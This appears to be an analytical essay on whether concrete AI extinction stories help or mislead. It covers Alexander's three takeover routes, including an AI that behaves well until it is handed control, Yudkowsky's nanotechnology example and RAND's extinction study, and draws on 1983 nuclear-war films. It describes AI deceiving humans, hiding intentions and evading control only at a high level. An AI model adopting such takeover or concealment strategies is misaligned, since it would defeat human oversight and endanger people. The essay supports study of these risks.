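# Whether publicising concrete AI extinction scenarios helps or gives people a false sense of security

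## The question: what a specific story can show and what it can hide

Concrete AI extinction scenarios are stories that describe, event by event, how an advanced AI might kill or overpower humanity. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a 2024 entry by Dakara and Pfau in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, defines them as narratives that make abstract risks more tangible and relatable. They range in length from a paragraph to much of a book.

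The danger in these stories comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. People who fear it usually fear misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They worry that this could lead to extinction or to disempowerment, a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025) that forecasters often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between zero and 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls extinction the expected outcome if researchers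 build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Many people who hear a warning about AI extinction ask how it would happen. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that the causal story leading from a training run to everyone's death still had too many gaps, and the writer Michael Shermer saw no pathway from AI to extinction. A concrete scenario responds to that complaint by naming particular steps through which AI kills or disempowers humanity. But people may conclude that guarding against those steps would remove the danger. This would give them a false sense of security, in which their concern falls more than the actual risk does.

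### Three routes and a bulletproof vest

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned this worry into a joke in early December 2026, in a short post on how AI could kill all humans. A man doubts that the CIA could kill him and demands one example of how it could. Someone answers that an agent could shoot him in the chest. The man says he will wear a bulletproof vest, and declares himself invincible. The conversation then turns to which small arms CIA agents carry and how good shop-bought vests are, though Alexander thinks the real problem lies many steps earlier.

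The comparison is fair up to a point. It works because everyone already accepts that the CIA has the people, money and experience to kill a private citizen. People who doubt the danger from AI often doubt that AI would have the means to cause human extinction, so it is reasonable for them to ask for details as evidence.

Alexander supplies the details anyway, describing three routes by which an AI could kill or disempower humanity. One is an engineered disease. An AI might gain access to a biological laboratory by intrusion, or openly for medical research, or it might find a person willing to help. The main doubt is whether an AI would choose this route, because if everyone died at once, the power stations and data centres would shut down and the AI would stop running too. The route therefore suits only an AI that does not care whether it continues to exist, and Alexander thinks such goals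 are unlikely.

Nanotechnology, meaning self-replicating machines on the scale of molecules, would get round this difficulty. Biological tools would produce a crude first generation, each generation would build a better one, and eventually the machines could form an industrial base that keeps the data centres running without people. But Alexander places them closer to the technology of the year 10,000 than to that of 2500, and accepts that they may be physically impossible. The only argument for their feasibility that he claims to understand is that life already consists of something similar.

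In the last of the three routes, the AI waits and behaves as well as today's models do. Some researchers report worrying signs, but the company releases the model after six extra weeks of safety work, partly for fear of losing to China. Employers give it most jobs, armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories fill with robots that can build more robots. At some point in the 2030s, or later in the century if the sceptics are right about the pace, robots outnumber people and the AIs can get rid of humanity however they like. Alexander admits that this raises many questions, such as whether there would be many AIs by then and whether people could bargain with some of them against the others. Governments might also refuse to automate their armies or threaten to destroy the data centres in retaliation, and engineers might be able to fit every robot with a self-destruct switch.

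Alexander replies that a superintelligence might discover mathematics that defeats the cryptography guarding the switches. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that week in the newsletter *AI #197* that the American government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption methods after recent advances in the field. Alexander remarked that people who would have called such a thing unrealistic a week earlier now treated it as already accounted for. Mowshowitz similarly concluded that anyone who lists the only things AI will do is reasoning from a bad premise.

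Alexander expects readers to try to fix the details anyway, for instance by requiring foam padding on the mops of robot housekeepers. He advises planning instead for a world in which AIs run the whole economy, possibly for centuries. Because a single failure of human control would be enough for an AI to succeed in that world, he argues that safety requires an AI that does not want to kill anyone, and a pause in development until researchers know how to make one. He expresses doubt about each of the three routes, so they do not support this conclusion on their own. It depends on a more abstract claim about living alongside something much more capable than humans.

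### General and specific arguments

A general argument for the danger is one that does not depend on any particular sequence of events. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, argue that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Their fifth claim is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Alexander defended one of these premises in October 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. That premise is easier to defend than any story about nanotechnology, but it does not specify what the AI would then do.

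Sam Clarke, who worked on a survey of AI risk scenarios, treated generality as a matter of degree. At the specific end, the argument is that AI capable of transforming the world may plausibly arrive this century, that events may then follow one particular course of failure, and that most of the value of the future would be lost as a result. At the general end, the argument is only that such AI may arrive this century and that shaping it would then be one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. Many arguments fall in between. For example, one can argue, without choosing among the many ways this could happen, that AI systems with undesirable goals could end up making the most important decisions.

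Clarke had two practical reasons for distinguishing general arguments for concern from those that depend on specific scenarios. First, critics sometimes treat the wide disagreement over which scenarios are plausible as an objection to the entire case for concern, but it affects only the second kind of argument. Second, the kind of argument that persuades someone ought to affect what they do next. If the best arguments are very general, they support a broad portfolio of work, while if they identify a particular kind of failure, they support work on that failure. Clarke thought the strongest available case was fairly general, and regretted that courses and reading lists did not usually lead with it.

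In reply, one critic granted that the general case is the most likely to be correct but objected that it offers very little help in solving the problem. Nobody can make a plan from "the climate is messed up", whereas "the Earth is warming because of greenhouse gases" suggests emitting less of them, taking them out of the air, or cooling the planet in some other way. The critic also imagined a researcher, Alice, who persuades a newcomer, Bob, that AI will have a huge impact on the world. Bob naturally thinks of discrimination and military uses. Alice says she is glad he agrees and sets him to work on training AI with human feedback, so that it does not acquire unintended goals. Based on the reasons he was given, Bob ought to be campaigning against AI in the military instead.

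Clarke accepted much of this and proposed using a general argument to motivate people, then thinking carefully about what will actually go wrong to guide action. This seems right for a person who has time for both. A news report or a conversation often has room for only one, so people still have to choose between the general argument and the story.

### The case for naming the steps

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, called for thinking about AI risks concretely and complained that people rarely do. It described a recurring exchange in which someone asks how AI would kill everyone and is told that the "how" does not matter, because a beginner who plays the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can be quite sure of losing without being able to predict the moves that will beat him. Now and then someone offers a half-plausible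 story, others explain why it would fail, and the defenders tell them that they have missed the point.

The author objected that intelligence is not the same as power. Any plan to kill everyone has to overcome practical, physical obstacles, and some plans face fewer than others. The author argued that defenders should therefore find the easiest ways to kill everyone and work on preventing those. The author went through four well-known stories, conceding that several were openly fiction, and found that the deaths came from engineered organisms, conventional warfare, missiles, or the slow loss of food, water and air. Governments already know something about some of these hazards. The author acknowledged the obvious counterargument, that there may be too many ways to die and that they may be barely preventable, but doubted it because killing literally everyone may be hard.

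The same post drew on Dubber and Lazar, who in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticised safety researchers for describing loss of control in "comparatively vague and a priori terms". In their view, showing that a catastrophe is conceivable does not help anyone decide what to do about it. It also leaves room for complacency, because readers who do not expect a sudden leap in AI ability may decide to wait for clearer signs. Vagueness can therefore produce a false sense of security too, which critics of concrete scenarios seldom discuss.

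Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, pressed the demand for detail much harder in November 2026. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he grants that superintelligence is possible and says the critical question is whether, how and why it would kill nearly everyone. He says extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then a few vague paragraphs on the killing. He rejects the comparison with playing chess against Carlsen because a chessboard has no supply chains. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that people would notice the preparations for a coordinated global attack. A scenario can leave out the details if superior intelligence converts easily into physical power, because the Carlsen comparison then holds. If the conversion is slow and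 visible, the answer to Kaveh's question depends mostly on those details.

Concreteness also makes a claim testable, as Vermeer's work at RAND shows. His three-person team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, they found, some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the population. Pandemics were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, but the team thought a deliberate attack could come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not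 make humans extinct, but the deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. The team ended up less sure of its hypothesis and with a better idea of what to guard. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommended research on AI safety, along with fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases and better pandemic surveillance, three measures that a general argument could hardly have produced.

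### The case against

A specific story can mislead people if they take one example for the whole case. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with a plea for more explanation of how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals, but asked writers to present each mechanism as one possibility among several. Otherwise, people may rule out or fix that mechanism and think they have solved the problem, or they may dismiss the whole case if the mechanism turns out to be partly wrong. The commenter sensibly limited this warning to cases where writers are unsure which mechanisms are dangerous.

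Some writers try to guard against the misreading by labelling the story, for example as a "lower-bound example", which describes the least a superintelligence could do without claiming that events will go that way. This is demanding for readers, who have to treat the story as evidence of ability but not as a forecast. Other writers avoid scenarios altogether. When asked in an online discussion why so few detailed ones exist, one researcher answered that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and that some reader with the right background will spot the error and use it against the author's whole view.

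In 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith told readers that language models were not going to destroy the human race, after eliminating the ways they might do it. Because the models could only talk, he argued, they would have to persuade people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or teach them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published in February 2026, he wrote that he had probably been right about the models of early 2023 but had since become much more worried about catastrophe. His earlier list of routes depended on what AI could do at the time.

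Security experts knew this pattern well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) criticised American officials for defending against particular plots, whether imagined or taken from recent attacks. Airports banned small blades after attackers used them on aircraft, and passengers had to take off their shoes after a man hid a bomb in his. Narrow fixes like these block one route and leave the others open, so they work only if the defenders guess right. They may also push attackers towards less protected targets, leaving nobody safer overall. Schneier argued that officials like narrow fixes anyway because they are visible, make for good campaigning, and protect careers, since the public asks after an attack why nobody had guarded that particular place. The same incentives would apply to a minister with a plan to stop a recently publicised AI scenario.

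A single vivid story can also push policy in the wrong direction. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on several ways in which the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, gives this as a reason to consider more than one scenario. People who fear misuse have reason to restrict powerful models to a trusted few, while people who fear that a few will seize power have reason to want wide access and more transparency. A reader who knows only one of these stories will overlook the other danger. The essay still favours being concrete about risk, and prefers restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks to broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. But its author guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", with many causes and no single event to blame. Such an outcome is hard to tell as a story, so people used to clear plots may not recognise it.

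The same essay expresses the hope that AI might at last make formal verification practical for complex, widely used software. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, which states precisely what the program must do or never do. If this made break-ins far harder, it would hinder an AI that needed to break into a laboratory's computers, but not the AI in Alexander's waiting route, whose customers give it the passwords. The value of such a narrow fix depends on how many routes it blocks.

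### The arithmetic of steps and routes

A few sums make this dependence easier to see. The numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them.

If a story has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, even when it makes the story more convincing, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments. A sceptic can fairly use this calculation against anyone who presents the story as a prediction. But 11% is the chance of that exact story, not the total risk, because an AI that fails at the sixth step might reach the same end by other means.

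Pessimists can also multiply probabilities. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI listed many things that must all go right for humanity to survive the arrival of human-level AI, including good technical work, enough time and competent organisations. He put the chance of ruin above 90%. If survival needs ten independent successes at 80% each, its chance is about 11%. Soares conceded that the successes are correlated, since a world able to solve one problem is more likely to solve the rest, so the true chance of survival is higher than the product. In the extreme case, where a single cause decides all ten, it is 80%. One commenter, titotal, noticed that Soares had not listed as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is what people who ask "how?" want explained.

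If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 67%. If defenders close one route, the chance that another succeeds is still 59%. Someone who had heard of only the closed route might think the danger was over, though it had fallen by only eight points. Correlation between the routes favours the sceptic here, because if all five succeed or fail together, the total risk is only 20%. But closing one route would then not reduce the risk at all, because the other four would succeed whenever that one would have.

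Independent chances describe accidents better than they describe an opponent, who can choose. Suppose an AI can make one attempt and has three routes, with chances of success of 60%, 55% and 30%. It will take the 60% route. If defenders close that route, the AI will take the next best, so the risk falls only from 60% to 55%. If they close the 55% route instead, the risk stays at 60%. Schneier makes a similar complaint about guarding the subway while the bomber takes the bus.

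The sceptic's best point is that several routes may need the same step, and blocking this shared step would hinder all of them. If every route in these examples needed the same step, a barrier there that held half the time would stop all of them whenever it held.

| Illustration | Risk at the start | One route closed completely | Barrier on a shared step that holds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
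| Five independent routes at 20% each | 67% | 59% | 34% |
| An AI that picks the best of 60%, 55% and 30% | 60% | 55% | 30% |

In both rows, a mediocre defence of the shared step is far more effective than a perfect defence of one route. Schneier recommended a similar approach to terrorism, combining intelligence work that finds attackers and cuts off their money, whatever their plans, with emergency services that reduce the harm from any attack. Concrete scenarios can therefore be very useful to a reader who compares several to find the steps they share, but a reader who stops at one cannot tell which steps are shared and which are peculiar to that plot.

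Vermeer's team found four steps that the routes to extinction share. The AI would have to acquire the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. The team concluded that an AI that missed any one of them would fail. This is a much stronger ground for reassurance than a rebuttal of any single story, but it depends on being able to block at least one of the steps. Alexander's waiting route shows why that may be difficult. In it, people give the AI control of physical systems, their cooperation and an automated supply chain in the ordinary course of business, because doing so is profitable. Blocking those steps would mean giving up much of what people want from AI, and Vermeer himself opposes a shutdown because people value those benefits.

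The remaining requirement is the objective, which is also where Alexander ends up. RAND defines it more narrowly than it needs to, since an AI does not have to want extinction for its own sake if humans are in the way of something else it wants. On control, critics of the RAND study argued that once an AI governs a population, it need not hurry and can set some people against others, as past perpetrators of genocide did with simple technology. Disempowerment has even fewer requirements, because an AI that keeps people as workers does not have to manage without them.

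## Two films of 1983 about nuclear war: WarGames and The Day After

Stories about AI extinction are too recent for anyone to know their lasting effect on policy, but two American films about nuclear war, both released in 1983, have a longer record. *WarGames*, a cinema thriller, shows a specific way a war could start. A teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes what he finds for a game, and nearly starts a world war. *The Day After*, a television film, shows the effects of nuclear war in specific detail, following people in Kansas and Missouri through an attack and its aftermath.

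### WarGames and the directive on computer security

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), traces the influence of *WarGames* through interviews and documents from the Reagan Library. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting on arms talks with 16 members of Congress, he described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said, "the problem is much worse than you think". A series of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the country's first directive on computer security.

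Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, head of computer science at RAND, had warned in 1967 that intruders could get into any network that many people used from unprotected places. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, that the engineers building the first such network asked not to be burdened with security, since the Russians would need decades to do anything similar. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* later doubted their own plot, Ware reassured them that a supposedly closed military computer could have an opening because officers liked to work from home. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was also concerned because he knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese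 systems. The film therefore brought a neglected warning to someone who could order a response, though it added no evidence.

It is less certain how much the film shaped the directive. An earlier account, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), describes Reagan happily retelling the plot to congressmen but does not mention the question to Vessey. A routing note filed with the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive, shows that a working group was revising a 1977 policy on telecommunications. The NSA had written the first draft, and according to the note, including computers significantly changed the policy's scope. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, so the film may be why computers were added.

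But the NSA also had something to gain. The privacy group EPIC's page *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, taking responsibility away from the civilian National Bureau of Standards. Government auditors had also been asking since 1982 for clearer rules on protecting sensitive data. Most likely, Reagan's question helped a plan that already had supporters, and some directive would have come even if he hadn't asked, perhaps covering only telecommunications.

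The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), set up a steering group under the president's national security adviser and a committee to write detailed policy. It made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for the security of these systems, with authority to approve standards, assess weaknesses in government computers and run a centre to certify equipment. It offered private firms encouragement, advice and some help. The NSA could examine another department's facilities only with the permission of that department's head. This role was more limited than Kaplan suggests when he writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones.

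Warren Reed of the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, told a House subcommittee in June 1985 that the directive was a move in the right direction. But his testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* (1985), also pointed out that the directive did not cover sensitive information unrelated to national security, such as people's earnings records, and had no specific provisions on staff training or on reporting computer abuse. These omissions mattered because the typical offender, unlike the boy in the film, was an insider. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) describes an American Bar Association survey, which found that people with access to a system were the more likely perpetrators of computer fraud and abuse. The directive instead gave priority to computers connected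 to telecommunications, which outsiders could reach.

The directive's published text also never mentions nuclear weapons. Near the end of *WarGames*, a computer concludes that the only way to win a nuclear war is not to fight one. The congressmen who heard Reagan retell the plot had just backed a new missile, the MX, in return for his promise to pursue arms control. His government acted on the film's computer break-in, one route to an accidental war, but the directive did not change the missiles. It was a clear example of a narrow fix, though a worthwhile one, since foreign governments were breaking into American systems.

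Congress soon cut it back, more out of concern for civil liberties than for security. In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that would have created a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" federal information. Critics feared that it would restrict what scientists and contractors could publish, and Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987. The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) then made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for the security of sensitive information in civilian federal computers, with the NSA as an adviser. It also required agencies to train their staff and write a security plan for each sensitive system, which filled some of the gaps Reed had found.

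There is some evidence that the directive made officials complacent. Reed thought the administration was, in a sense, waiting to see whether the directive would take care of problems it did not address, and called this potentially "a high risk approach". In 1985 his office surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every system vulnerable. It later examined nine agencies that were developing important new systems and found that none had treated security as a basic requirement. Kaplan says interest in the subject lapsed again until about 1997. This looks like a false sense of security, but nobody measured how worried officials were before and after the directive. They may have had other priorities, as they did when they ignored Ware.

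### The Day After and its audience

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people, the largest audience for any television film to that date. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, the film historian Deron Overpeck (2012) studied what the film's makers, supporters and opponents expected, and how viewers responded. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons) organised viewing parties, hoping to win recruits. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone.

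Immediately after the film, ABC showed a live discussion on its programme *Viewpoint*. The secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared first and said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American policy had been based on this view for decades. The panel that followed included two former secretaries, Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara, the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, the conservative writer William F. Buckley, the astronomer Carl Sagan, and Elie Wiesel. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and objected to making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with petrol, each worrying about who had more matches. The studio audience members who spoke were calm and well informed, and several had taken notes. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

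*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some conducted before the film and some after it. The study also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or nuclear weapons, and no new antinuclear movement followed. The one surprising change was that people rallied behind Reagan. Shultz may have contributed by presenting the government's policy as the answer to the film within minutes of its end. According to Overpeck, *Time* reported a poll in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and more thought a nuclear war unlikely. Meyer is very unlikely to have intended that result. However, a single poll in the days after a broadcast is weak evidence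 of a lasting change.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same respondents again afterwards. The film and the controversy around it substantially affected how much people thought about nuclear war, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. Respondents became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one and less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had seen the film. Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, and Crossen and colleagues found no new movement when they looked for changes in behaviour.

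Many of these shifts also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the controversy had contributed to the film's impact, which is plausible given weeks of magazine covers and public meetings. It is also hard to separate the film's effect from that of other news using the survey, since Soviet negotiators, for example, walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Laboratory studies of vividness can isolate a story's effect better, though with far smaller audiences.

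According to Overpeck, a quantitative study by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman supported the view that *The Day After* hardly changed opinion on policy, but found that it made nuclear war seem a more important political and social concern to many viewers.

*The Day After* had little scope to change opinion on policy, because as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a nuclear freeze in 1982, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one. The film also contained almost nothing on how to prevent a war, as the White House complained, so viewers relied on what they already thought. A television news programme followed two families, one on each side of the debate. Both understood the film as an argument against deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The Bartons, who wanted a freeze, thought it would wake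 up the complacent, while the Levys, who supported deterrence, dismissed it as propaganda. Schofield and Pavelchak did find a change in beliefs about survival, which the film dealt with more directly. At the time, one Pentagon official had claimed that everyone would make it through a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

### Whether The Day After changed arms policy

Reagan's reaction is the best evidence that The Day After had a larger effect. He watched a tape of it about six weeks before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", a phrase he repeated in his memoirs. He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure that there was never a nuclear war. Two days after the broadcast, he said publicly that people already knew what the film showed and that his policies were meant to prevent such a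 war.

It is hard to see a change of course in Reagan's later decisions. According to Overpeck, the film convinced him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he ordered faster research on his planned missile defence. But he had announced that plan in March 1983, before either film appeared, and he kept insisting on placing new American missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on his foreign policy.

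The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles could be credited to *The Day After*, but it has several other explanations. The Los Angeles Times account dates the first signs of a thaw to mid-1983, months before the broadcast, and credits Reagan's own impulses, Shultz's diplomacy and, later, the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev as Soviet leader. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2018) argues that Reagan had always feared nuclear weapons and that *WarGames* only reinforced this. There was also a real scare in early November 1983, when the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. *The Day After* may have deepened a fear that Reagan already had, but the evidence does not show that it changed what he did.

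Reagan saw both films within about four months, and only the less harrowing one led to a new policy. *WarGames* led him to ask a narrow question that a general could answer in a week, and officials had a plan ready. *The Day After* frightened him more but did not suggest any particular remedy. Two films are not enough to establish a general pattern, but if there is one, a story that shows a single fixable flaw is more likely to produce action, and that action is more likely to be a narrow fix.

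### From nuclear films to AI stories

In 1983 both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, and in one poll from late 1981 three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Meyer did not have to persuade anyone that the missiles were real or that they could destroy Kansas City, and Vessey could find out whether a break-in was possible by asking people who were already breaking into similar computers. A storyteller writing about superintelligence has to convince the audience that such a system will exist and that it could do what the plot requires. Researchers can test some steps of the plot on present AI systems, but they cannot examine the system in the story. A film about AI with as many viewers as *The Day After* might therefore need to change more beliefs, and would give sceptics more to dispute.

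A misaligned superintelligence could also look for a way around each safeguard, whereas a missile cannot look for a new way to launch after engineers remove one cause of accidental launch. Computer security is a closer comparison here, because intruders adapt to defences. In about 1997, some 13 years after Reagan signed the directive, an NSA test team got into the Defense Department's networks using equipment that anyone could buy. Kaplan said that later teams testing military networks always got in as well, and that the Pentagon had shifted its focus to detecting intruders quickly and repairing the damage. That approach only makes sense if the defenders can still make repairs after an attack succeeds.

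## Yudkowsky and Soares: the nanotechnology example and the story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued for about twenty years that humanity would have no chance to repair its defences after a superintelligence attacked. He has used two well-known concrete scenarios to explain why. In 2022 he described in a few sentences how an AI could kill everyone with nanotechnology. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. One of its three parts tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. They offered both scenarios as examples rather than predictions, but critics still attacked the details.

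### The nanotechnology example

Yudkowsky's 2022 text is a long list of reasons to expect that a very powerful AI built with present techniques would kill everyone. Near the top, he claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with some reasonable means of affecting the world would soon no longer need human infrastructure. He supports this with the nanotechnology example, in which an AI with internet access obtains biological materials through ordinary commercial channels, helped by a person who does not know that the client is an AI. The materials form a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

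He calls this his lower-bound model of how such an AI would kill everyone. Suppose an AI can choose among many plans and picks the one most likely to work. If the nanotechnology plan is among them and would succeed with probability p, the AI's chance of success is at least p, even if it picks a different plan. But the reasoning holds only if the plan is available. If chemistry rules it out, the example is no help in judging how likely the AI's best plan is to work.

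Yudkowsky also uses the term lower bound for the technology itself. He says he uses nanotechnology as his example because earlier analyses had worked out in some detail the least that it should physically be able to do, and even that would be enough. The best known of these analyses is the engineer Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. One lower bound therefore depends on the other, and both fail if Drexler and his successors were too optimistic about the chemistry.

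### The chess argument

Many readers reject the example because they cannot believe one of its steps. The usual reply is the chess argument, that a beginner can be confident of losing to Magnus Carlsen without foreseeing his moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. A beginner rated 1,000 playing a champion rated 2,800 can therefore expect about 0.00003 points per game, or one point in some 32,000 games. The formula is unreliable for gaps this wide, but the champion would still be the overwhelming favourite.

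That confidence comes from a huge record of games in which both players started with the same pieces. Nobody has such a record for humanity against a superintelligence, and humanity would start with nearly all the pieces, including the power stations, factories and armies. A player who begins with an extra queen can beat a much stronger opponent. So the two sides disagree about how large a head start intelligence can overcome, and chess cannot settle that. Kaveh makes a version of this point when he complains that a chessboard has no supply chains. People who like the comparison can answer that an AI would choose when to begin, and could wait until its owners had handed over many of the pieces, as they do in the last of Alexander's three routes.

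Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on how an AI takeover might go, gave a more useful version in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted the chess argument but thought people could still name the channels through which an attack would come, and he discussed computer intrusion, biological weapons, robots, and bargains with human groups or governments. This falls somewhere in the middle of Clarke's range from specific to general arguments. A weaker chess player who cannot calculate the winning combination may still see which side of the board is open and put a piece there. Shulman's version risks leaving some channels out, but it gives sceptics something to examine, because experts know a good deal about how hard it is to attack or defend through each of the channels he lists.

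### Objections from biology and chemistry

Yudkowsky recalls that when he first used the nanotechnology example, critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without a computer the size of a planet. The problem is to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicted many of these shapes almost as accurately as laboratory measurements, using an ordinary amount of computing power. Yudkowsky says he has heard the objection less since then.

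The critics were wrong about that step, and their mistake is a fair warning to anyone who dismisses a scenario because one part looks too hard. But AlphaFold 2 solved a smaller problem than the one in the example. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and living cells already make proteins. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines made from diamond-like carbon, because nobody has built one.

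Yudkowsky calls these machines "diamondoid bacteria". In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal looked into the research behind the phrase and found that the phrase came from Yudkowsky, not the scientific literature. The nearest field was diamondoid mechanosynthesis, a proposal to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically, a few at a time. Nearly all the work was theory and computer simulation, and the few experimental attempts had achieved very little. titotal concluded that such machines were unlikely to arrive soon, even with an AI's help.

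Part of a possible answer is in Yudkowsky's own list, where he argues that a much smarter mind would need far less evidence than people do. A single yes-or-no observation can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 perfectly chosen observations could in principle pick out one hypothesis from about a million (2^20). An AI that came near this limit would need few experiments. However, real experiments are seldom so informative, and a chemical reaction takes the same time however intelligent the experimenter is. Skill at choosing experiments also would not help if the machines cannot work.

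His comparison with games has a similar weakness. He points out that AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero could practise that fast because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can run millions of games. Yudkowsky acknowledges elsewhere in the list that nobody could afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and argues from this that engineers could not train a safe AI for such work by trial and error. An AI that wanted nanotechnology for its own purposes would face the same expense, and would also have to hide its failures.

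Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve him. Alexander similarly criticised people who treat one failed prediction as proof that all predictions fail. The missed date is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's judgement of how close nanotechnology is, but it has much less bearing on whether an AI could defeat humanity in some other way.

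### The argument without nanotechnology

A good objection to the nanotechnology example should reduce a reader's concern somewhat, even though defenders can rightly say that it was only ever an example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a hostile superintelligence would succeed 90% of the time if nanotechnology is feasible and 40% of the time if it is not. If the reader gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of being feasible, the total chance of success is 65%. If reading titotal lowers that 50% to 10%, the total falls to 45%. A reader who stops worrying altogether has therefore acquired a false sense of security, but defenders who leave their own estimate unchanged are in effect claiming that the example never supported anything.

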